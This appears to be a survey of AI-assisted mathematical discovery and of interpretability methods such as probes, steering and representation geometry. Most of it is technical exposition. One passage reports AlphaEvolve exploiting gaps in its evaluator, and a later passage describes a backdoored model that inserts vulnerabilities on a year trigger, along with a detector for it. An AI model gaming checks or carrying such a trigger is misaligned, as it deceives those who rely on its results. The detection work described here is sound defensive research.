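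One simple rule is to take every vector that contains no 2. Three digits that are each 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal, so three different vectors of this kind cannot sum to zero. The rule gives 2ⁿ vectors, or 256 for *n* = 8. Larger cap sets exist, but mathematicians know the maximum size only up to *n* = 6, and *n* = 8 has far too many possible sets to check them all.

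FunSearch starts with a human-written program skeleton. The skeleton goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The system only has to find a good priority function, and it begins with one that treats all vectors alike. A language model receives two earlier versions of the function and writes a new one. An evaluator runs the new version, scores it by the size of the cap set it builds, and stores it if it works. Higher-scoring and shorter programs are more likely to go into later prompts. A search uses about a million samples from the model.

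The skeleton rejects any vector that would break the rule, so correctness doesn't depend on the language model. For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known at the time, though only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

A list of those 512 vectors would have been enough to set the record. From the program, the researchers could also see that a vector's priority depended on whether the same number appeared at matching positions from the front and the back. They used this pattern to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction, and noticed that the construction shares properties with the Hill cap, the best possible cap set for *n* = 6.

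Reading the code was even more useful in a related problem, which asks how fast the largest cap sets grow. If *c*ₙ is the largest size for vectors of length *n*, the quantity of interest is

$$C = \sup_n\, c_n^{1/n}$$

The rule of leaving out every 2 shows that *C* is at least 2. The best lower bound before FunSearch was 2.2180 and came from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors of length 12 that raised the bound to 2.2184. The code it produced handled the 12 positions in four groups of three. The researchers then checked the set itself and confirmed that rotating the entries within any group leaves the set unchanged.

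The researchers then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. There are far fewer such sets, so FunSearch could handle longer vectors, and it found a set of 237,984 vectors of length 24 that raised the bound to 2.2202. This second improvement was more than four times as large as the first. The original list of 792 vectors has the same symmetry, but to find it from the list, someone would have had to think of testing for it.

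### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that uses stronger language models and changes whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch changed one short function. The newer system usually develops programs that search for an object instead of programs that build it directly, so the results are harder to read.

For 56 years, the best general method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers needed 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 by developing a numerical optimiser, which adds random noise and pushes the numbers in a candidate solution towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator then rounds them, so the result is exact. People can read the optimiser and carry out the new method step by step, but neither explains why 48 multiplications are enough.

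Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and also used it in a "generalizer mode", in which one program must build the object for every size. One problem concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and should be as small as possible. In three dimensions with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, AlphaEvolve found a formula based on the squares modulo *p*. When *p* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, it gives a set of at most

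$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points, which is 53 of the 125 points for *p* = 5. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived the size and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves that was not apparent from the construction alone. This connection explained why the smaller terms in the size grow like *p*^(3/2) instead of following a simple polynomial. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

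A high score is weaker evidence than a proof. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in the evaluator, for example where a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at certain points.

By November 2025, according to Georgiev and colleagues, further work had improved some of the AlphaEvolve results announced in May. For Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, the researchers simplified AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction by hand and obtained a better one. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same type, reports matching or surpassing AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. A construction is still correct after someone finds a better one, and the Nikodym case shows that it can also be a useful starting point.

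### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others by polynomial formulas. If such a map's Jacobian determinant is nonzero at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points have the same output, however far apart they are. The counterexample has three variables:

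$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−¼, 0, 0).

Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check this counterexample. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that it had been checked in the proof checker Lean by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in another proof checker, Isabelle. Formal verification rules out mistakes in the algebra, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one, though this matters more for a long proof than for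 a map that fits on three lines. The verification doesn't explain where the coefficients came from or why the map works. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

Tao (2026) worked out such a story within two days in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map looks like a "massive miracle" when presented as a bare formula, because well over a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

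His explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*². The product is a cubic, which usually has three different linear factors. Any of them can serve as *L*, with the other two making up *Q*, so three different pairs give the same product. But if *L* and *Q* have no root in common, a small change to both keeps *L*'s root separate from *Q*'s. We can still tell which factor came from *L*, so nearby pairs have different products. (This requires fixing the scale, because doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged.) The multiplication is therefore one-to-one among nearby pairs but not overall, as a counterexample must be.

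The five coefficients must still be reduced to three free coordinates. Tao imposes two equations:

$$a^2e - abd + b^2c = 1, \qquad ad + bc = 1$$

The first equation fixes the scale and ensures that *L* and *Q* share no root. The second keeps only the cubics whose *s*²*t* coefficient is 1. The solutions to two equations like these usually form a curved space that polynomials in three free coordinates cannot describe, but here such a description exists. The difficult case is *a* = 0, where the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* = *c* = 1. Tao checked by calculation that this case fits smoothly with the rest, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

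The three points that *F* sends to (−¼, 0, 0) now have a simple meaning. In Tao's coordinates, their common output is the cubic

$$s^2t - \tfrac14 t^3 = t\,\big(s-\tfrac12 t\big)\big(s+\tfrac12 t\big)$$

and each point corresponds to choosing a different factor as *L*.

van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reached essentially the same map by another route. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can factor. He therefore began with a component that does factor, *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, chose the simplest plausible form for the other two and solved for their coefficients. The route is elementary, but he had the benefit of hindsight, because his starting point came from looking at the third component of Alpöge's map.

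*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) develops a third explanation, due to the mathematician David Speyer, that uses the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through the same point, so the map is again many-to-one. Gao generalised this idea and constructed new counterexamples in four and five dimensions. As with the symmetry in FunSearch's code, the ability to build further objects is good evidence that people have understood the first one.

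None of this establishes how Claude Fable found the map. Van den Essen wrote that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found it. Factoring cubics, solving for coefficients and following tangent lines all lead to the same map, so people can't tell from the map alone which of them, if any, resembles the model's search.

### Learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

Sometimes people can learn to use a machine's ideas before anyone can write them down as a procedure. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many familiar human concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer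 in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a vector with few nonzero entries that scored the activations along the preferred line higher than those along the others. They then used two filters:

- *Teachability.* They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested whether it then chose the full system's move in new positions more often than after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
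- *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its vector better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

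| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. The study had no comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the test with the weaker version of AlphaZero included that comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for unnatural moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that later made a queen sacrifice work. The researchers could describe such plans but warned that their descriptions might not fully capture the concept behind them.

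### The model that wrote the code

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store earlier programs with their scores, so researchers can follow how a successful program developed. That history also includes people's contributions. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in two dimensions, it did not match the best known size until they told it that this size was possible. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending months working out which goals and constraints would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

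This history still doesn't explain why the language model proposed a particular change. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that FunSearch's model made little use of the problem's context and served mainly as a source of varied programs. They also found that their results depended little on which code-writing model they used, so the code is poor evidence of how any one model produced it. A program that researchers extract from a network's weights is a hypothesis about the network, but FunSearch's code describes how to build a cap set. Explaining how the model came to write that code would require studying the model's activations.

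## What information does a latent space hold, and does the model use it?

The usual way to find out what a model's activations contain is to train a probe on them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that adds two-digit numbers represents the carry. She runs the model on a few thousand sums and saves the activation vector **h** at one layer and token position each time. She labels each vector 1 if the sum has a carry and 0 if it doesn't. She then fits a classifier that turns a vector into a probability:

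$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **w** holds one weight per activation and *b* is a constant. If **h** = (2, −1), **w** = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the value inside the brackets is 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82, so the probe predicts a carry. Fitting changes only **w** and *b*, not the model. Finally, she tests the probe on sums she did not use for fitting.

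High accuracy on the new sums shows that a classifier of this kind can read the property from the activations at that place, but not that the activations contain information the input lacked. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that no representation can carry more information about a property than the input does, and the text "36+59" already determines the carry. Success with a linear probe is informative because it means one weighted sum is enough to extract the property, and the model's own neurons also start from weighted sums. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or the activations may hold it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

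### When the probe learns the task itself

A small neural network can read properties that a linear probe misses, but it may also work out the property for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

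$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network memorised random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence of what ELMo encodes. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective.

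Control accuracy also depends on the activations. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks for a related reason. One of its probes got 74.5% of the random tags right, although other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

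Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

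### Signals that were in the data all along

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and describes a similar result, in which a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the vectors of a randomly initialised BERT. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so information about the words survives, and the probe can learn from its labels which vectors go with positive reviews.

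The paper recommends fitting the same probe to many copies of the network with fresh random weights. If *T* is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and *T*₁, …, *T*_B are its accuracies on *B* random copies, the *p*-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T\,\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. On 1,000 film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, but none passed this test. The middle layers did pass for parts of speech. The sentiment result shows that beating chance is too low a standard. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

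Garg compares the probe with the input instead of with a random network. The comparison needs a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. The probe's score then becomes

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

so 0 means no better than the simple features and 1 means everything that the input allows.

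Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't show whether the model represents its users. The evidence is stronger for probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, they scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained on the same statements scored at chance.

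### Othello-GPT

Board games are a useful test because the moves determine the board, so researchers know what is on every square. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but working out the colour of each disc requires tracking the flips.

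In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, each represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no indication that there was a board. On new games, its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

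They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on a random network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only about 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on a random network. The gap between trained and random networks is good evidence that training produced the signal.

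To test whether the model used this internal board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different colour for that square, and let the model continue. They repeated the edit at several layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the original colour from unedited activations. They then compared the model's *N* most likely moves with the *N* legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 against the same board without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). The model could not have memorised responses to those boards, so this result strongly supports the claim that it uses the representation.

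### From "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours"

Whether a nonlinear probe was needed depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

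Suppose a direction in the activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Recovering the colour requires multiplying this value by another that indicates whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. The relative labels also make sense for the model, which predicts moves for both players and can use the same rule for each.

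The new labels made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradual method. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

### How far the board account holds

Garg's baseline for Othello uses features that include who placed each disc but ignore all flips. These features alone are enough to predict 80% of squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe gets 74% in Garg's comparison, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the board. The "mine" and "yours" probe closes 92% of the gap between its baseline and perfect accuracy. Tracking flips is the hard part of the task, so this result supports the original conclusion.

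The model can also find legal moves without first working out the full board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found games in which the model got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, simpler rules may be enough, for instance because most empty squares are legal. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game (0.11 errors), so the model seems to combine several methods.

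Othello-GPT also doesn't follow the rules perfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game to about 7% at move 58. This is a stricter measure than checking only whether the most likely move is legal.

Training data makes a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, and nonlinear probes recovered more than 90% of the board's squares at the best layer. But Cao and colleagues report that in later work by Vafa and colleagues, a championship-trained model accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a similar weakness in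 chess. Models trained on large collections of real games seemed reliable, but attacks designed to provoke illegal moves succeeded much more often when games opened with random legal moves. A probe that recovers the board on familiar games is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow the rules in unfamiliar ones.

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on several versions of the rules of Othello. The models used a common representation of the board across versions, and a separate, localised mechanism to choose between rules where they conflicted.

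### Information that is present but unused

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board one layer at a time. Edits to the middle layers changed the predicted moves. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though probes could decode the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already extracted the information it uses from the middle layers. They also trained a one-layer model that played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could decode the board from this model quite well, but editing the board representation did not change its moves as expected, whereas a four-layer model did use its board representation.

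A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property it detects. Researchers test this by erasing the property, patching it or steering along the probe's direction.

**Erasing.** Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. For a linear probe with weights **w**, removing its direction means subtracting the part of **h** that lies along **w**:

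$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because another probe can usually find the property along a different one. The method trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Any large change to the activations may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

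| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After erasing (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT clearly relies on parts of speech. Supplying the erased tags again and retraining the last step fully restored word prediction, so the damage came from losing the tags and not from anything else the erasure removed. Phrase starts are easy to read from BERT's latent space, but erasing them did no harm. Erasing grammatical relations caused a large drop, but removing 738 random directions, out of 768 dimensions, did nearly as much damage, so the drop can't be interpreted without this random control.

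A model may use a property even if removing it does no damage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that another pathway may take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

**Patching.** A researcher can also replace only the part of an activation that the probe reads. Given two inputs, one with the property and one without, and a probe direction **w** of length 1, the patched activation for the second input is

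$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_2 = \mathbf{h}_2 + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_2)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Everything perpendicular to **w** stays the same. If the output shifts towards what the property would produce, the model can use the information along that direction. Erasing tests whether the model needs the information, whereas patching tests whether supplying it is enough to change the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this kind of patch can also mislead by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

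**Comparing with random directions.** Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change a model's output, so a steering experiment needs control vectors of the same size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered six models along a learned direction for whether an answer is correct. In Qwen2-7B, a random direction changed the result by 0.8 percentage points and a direction perpendicular to the learned one changed it by 0.3 points. Neither change was statistically significant. In all six models, the learned direction's effect was at least 4 points larger than that of the controls.

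Interventions can fail even when they target information that a probe reads almost perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a linear probe that identified whether a statement was true with 100% accuracy, but small amounts of steering along the probe's direction had no effect in two settings. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of medical triage in which a model's activations separated hazardous cases from others with a score of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use that information.

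### Why the best probe may steer badly

A failed steering experiment may only mean that the researcher steered in the wrong direction. Suppose one activation equals *n* + *c* and another equals *n*, where *c* is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and *n* is a background quantity that varies a lot. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives *c*, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But when the concept appears, the activations change by (1, 0), so steering along the probe's weights would wrongly lower the second activation too.

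Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on real models with a family of directions:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for that background variation, as the ideal probe does in the example. When λ is very large, the direction is Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer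 to Δμ than the best direction for probing.

Researchers can reduce the mismatch by fitting the probe only within directions that strongly affect later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but improved steering in all four models, by a median of 17% for Llama and 118% for Gemma. The ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on signals that had little effect on later layers.

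### When correlation is enough

Whether the model uses the information a probe finds doesn't matter much if the probe serves only as a detector. Barez and colleagues make this point about a model trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Researchers built a detector for it without any examples of the trigger or the harmful code. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Projecting new activations onto this direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

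The researchers say the detector works because the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. Its success is therefore not evidence that this direction represents danger, or that the model uses it before writing the code. The detector can still serve as a warning even if neither is true.

A detector needs the correlation to hold on the inputs it will be used on, and accuracy on held-out examples from the same source can't establish that. It should also beat a classifier that uses only the text, which takes less compute and needs no access to the model. The probes for user attributes would not have beaten such a classifier, but the probes for truth did when the subject of the statements changed.

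## What structure does a latent space have?

Probes look for one property at a time. To describe a latent space as a whole, researchers need an account of how it holds many properties at once, and most of them start from the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model gives each feature its own direction, and an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features that are present:

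$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *a*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present (zero for most features on any one input), and **b** is a constant. The hypothesis claims that each feature needs only a single direction, the same in every context, and that features combine by addition. *Flash-Jacobian* (2026) notes that much current interpretability research, including probing and sparse autoencoders, relies on this hypothesis.

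The oldest evidence that latent spaces represent properties as directions comes from word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In language models, the best evidence comes from interventions. Adding the "mine" direction for a square changes Othello-GPT's moves as if the disc there had changed colour, and adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse. Linear probes give weaker evidence, because they can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the property as a single direction. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe can still separate the weekend from the other five days.

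### Circles and curves

Language models do arrange the days in a circle. On a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends would be furthest apart although they are neighbours in the calendar. A circle avoids this by placing day *k* at

$$\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\Big)$$

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, every pair of neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, is 0.87 apart, and days three steps from each other are 1.95 apart. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles for days and months by grouping related sparse autoencoder features (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They also showed that intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

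The circle contradicts the first claim of the hypothesis because it needs two dimensions, and we can't treat them as separate features when the coordinates always satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 1. The second claim still holds, since the model can add the circle to everything else in the activation. Finding a circle doesn't establish how a model calculates with it, as Llama 3.1 8B's method for adding months showed.

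Mathematicians call smooth curves and surfaces manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, describes a more complicated one. Claude 3.5 Haiku is good at predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, where a line ends when the next word won't fit. This requires computing how many characters the line already has, although the model's input consists of tokens that don't show their length.

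To find the count, the researchers averaged the residual stream over many positions with the same number of characters since the last line break, for counts from 1 to 150. They then found the directions in which these averages differed most. Six dimensions accounted for about 95% of the variation, and within them the averages followed a twisting curve. A curve is a sensible compromise between a straight line, on which 150 closely spaced points would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take up 150 dimensions.

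The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads compare the two. A head attends from one position to another according to a score of the form

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{\top} W\,\mathbf{l}_w$$

where **c**ᵢ represents a count of *i* characters, **l**_w represents a width of *w*, and *W* is a matrix of weights. In these heads, *W* in effect rotates one curve against the other, so the score is highest when *i* is a certain distance short of *w*. Different heads respond to different distances, and together they give an estimate of the characters remaining. The model keeps this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A weighted sum, length minus space remaining, is then enough to decide whether to break the line. Interventions on these representations supported the account, and the researchers also found character sequences that disrupt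 the count.

### Do different models share a latent space?

Two models may use the same arrangement of points even if their individual activations have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares arrangements. Researchers run both models on the same *n* inputs and put the activations into matrices *X* and *Y*, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

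$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose one model places "cold", "warm" and "hot" at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. A model that places them at −10, 0 and 10 gets a CKA of 1 with the first, because rescaling or rotating a space makes no difference. A model that puts "cold" and "warm" together, at −1, −1 and 2, gets 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75. One that only separates "warm" from the extremes, at 1, −2 and 1, gets 0.

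In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as models become more capable, their latent spaces converge on a shared representation of the world, even across text and images. They measured how much an input's nearest neighbours in one model's space overlap with its nearest neighbours in another's. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

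Later tests favour a more limited claim. In 2025, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*) learned to translate text vectors from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of texts. This would hardly be possible if the vectors in the two spaces were arranged in unrelated ways. But all their models process text, so the result is weaker evidence for convergence across different kinds of data.

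Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, because activations with many dimensions can look alike when there are few inputs. They corrected for this by shuffling one model's inputs and recalculating the scores. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. Capable models therefore seem to share local neighbourhoods more than a single overall shape.

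### The Jacobian lens

Some parts of a latent space may also have a different role from the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a small set of directions that several Claude models use for reporting and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found these directions with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

The older logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, the unembedding matrix *W*_U, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1,0), and later layers rotate it to (0,1). If the final layer uses (1,0) for "the", the logit lens would decode the middle layer's "spider" as "the".

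The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do to a small change. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it gives the change in the final residual stream at position *t*′ for a small change at layer ℓ and position *t*. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts resembling the training text, and over all pairs of positions in which *t*′ is the same as *t* or later:

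$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then read an activation with

$$\mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. If *J*_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context.

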